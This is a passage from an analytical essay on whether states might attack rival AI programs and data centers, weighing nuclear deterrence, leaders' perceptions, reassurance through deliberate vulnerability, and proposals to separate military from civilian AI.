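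To escape this situation, a state with AGI would have to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or block every weapon the enemy launched. Fearon considers both very unlikely. The attacker would need to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at the same time. Thousands of people and machines would have to perform correctly in an operation nobody can rehearse. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the whole attack would succeed only 37 percent of the time. Planners could improve those odds with backups, but the defender could add decoys. A near-perfect missile defense would encourage the enemy to deliver its bombs in other ways, such as by smuggling them into ports. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defense.

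If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons make war ruinous and also limit how much a rival's AI could change a war's outcome. That limit would reduce the motive for sabotage and chip controls as well as for war.

But Fearon's argument is strongest where a state's survival is at stake. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the first stage of an attack on Taiwan, and that countries might use AI to take territory that a nuclear opponent does not consider vital. In such disputes, AI could still shift power substantially. He also thinks fear in a crisis is more dangerous than a planned first strike, since each side might worry that the other is about to attack.

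His argument doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons, such as Bahrain and the UAE. The American troops stationed in both countries gave Iran a reason to attack. A government that wants to protect valuable computing equipment from a rival would do better to put it in a nuclear-armed country than in a Gulf state, however cheap the Gulf's energy is.

Discussion of attacks on AI programs has continued in Washington, where the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published a report in August 2026 that covers strikes on Chinese data centers. The best argument for such strikes is that they would destroy chips that are hard for China to replace, which could set China back longer than the year or two it takes to put up new buildings. But even a long delay would hardly justify war with a nuclear-armed country, and Washington can already withhold chips through export controls.

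### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, governments might still attack, because leaders act on what they believe AI will do. This is Mueller's main point. A government that expects its rival to gain an unbeatable weapon next year has the same motive to strike whether or not that expectation is correct.

Mueller therefore advises the country that leads in AI not to exaggerate what AI will do for its military. The White House announcement of Stargate, eight months before he published this advice, conflicted with it because the companies called the project a strategic capability for national security. Mueller acknowledges that the American government has limited influence here, because AI companies have a strong interest in promising investors spectacular results.

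China's leaders may not want to stop American AI anyway. Mueller suggests they might let American companies make the expensive discoveries, then copy the results and use them better. Espionage would be very useful for that strategy, but sabotage would be counterproductive. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. The available evidence on China's behavior fits the copying strategy better than preparation for an attack. Beijing was emphasizing the use of AI throughout the economy, and American officials were accusing Chinese companies of copying American models.

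Specialists disagree about whether a faster race would make misjudgments less likely. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so fast and open progress could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is dangerous because hurried companies and governments neglect safety and security. Bas and Coe's finding that a rival waits to attack until success seems close supports Brundage's view, since rapid progress would bring that moment sooner.

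### Making American restraint believable

Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack into protection, threats and reassurance. The UAE has mostly chosen protection. The United States can already threaten retaliation, which should discourage large attacks but works badly against small or deniable ones. If a data center's cooling fails, for example, its owner may never find out whether a foreign agent caused the failure. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter a state that is behind in AI, because that state would gladly lose its own data centers if the leader lost better ones.

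Reassurance has to convince a rival that it will be safe even if it loses the race. Mueller lists options such as more openness about American programs and joint development of AI by American and Chinese companies. He also mentions deliberately leaving American data centers vulnerable to attack, an idea he takes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. China would then know that it could stop the United States if American leaders abused their advantage, so it would have less need to strike early.

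Deliberate vulnerability would be very difficult to arrange. Private companies own most of the data centers, and there are so many that China might not believe it could disable enough of them. A company whose investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a site will also want to protect it, as the UAE now does. Moving data centers underground makes them safer from drones but harder to watch by satellite, so rivals are less certain what is inside.

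The best place to build a data center depends on a government's strategy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favor remote sites, so that an attack wouldn't kill many civilians and lead to a larger war. But Mueller notes that a state that relies on threats to deter attacks might prefer to build near a city, because an attacker would then have more reason to expect a violent response.

American promises of restraint also have a credibility problem. Mueller warns that foreign governments will give more weight to Washington's actions than to its words, and that they tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Chip sales could in principle be such a reward, but Washington changed its rules on them so often in 2025 and 2026 that Beijing had little reason to rely on them.

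A more modest proposal would separate military AI from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, think limits on AI itself would be almost impossible to verify, because inspectors would have to see industrial and military secrets. They suggest that the leading states and companies agree on standards, such as separate hardware, that make military systems recognizable. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets.

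The proposal mainly concerns weapons, but the attacks on AWS raise the same problem for cloud computing. If armed forces kept all their computing in separate buildings, Iran would have had a weaker excuse for hitting the servers that Gulf banks used, but it would also have known which buildings to attack.
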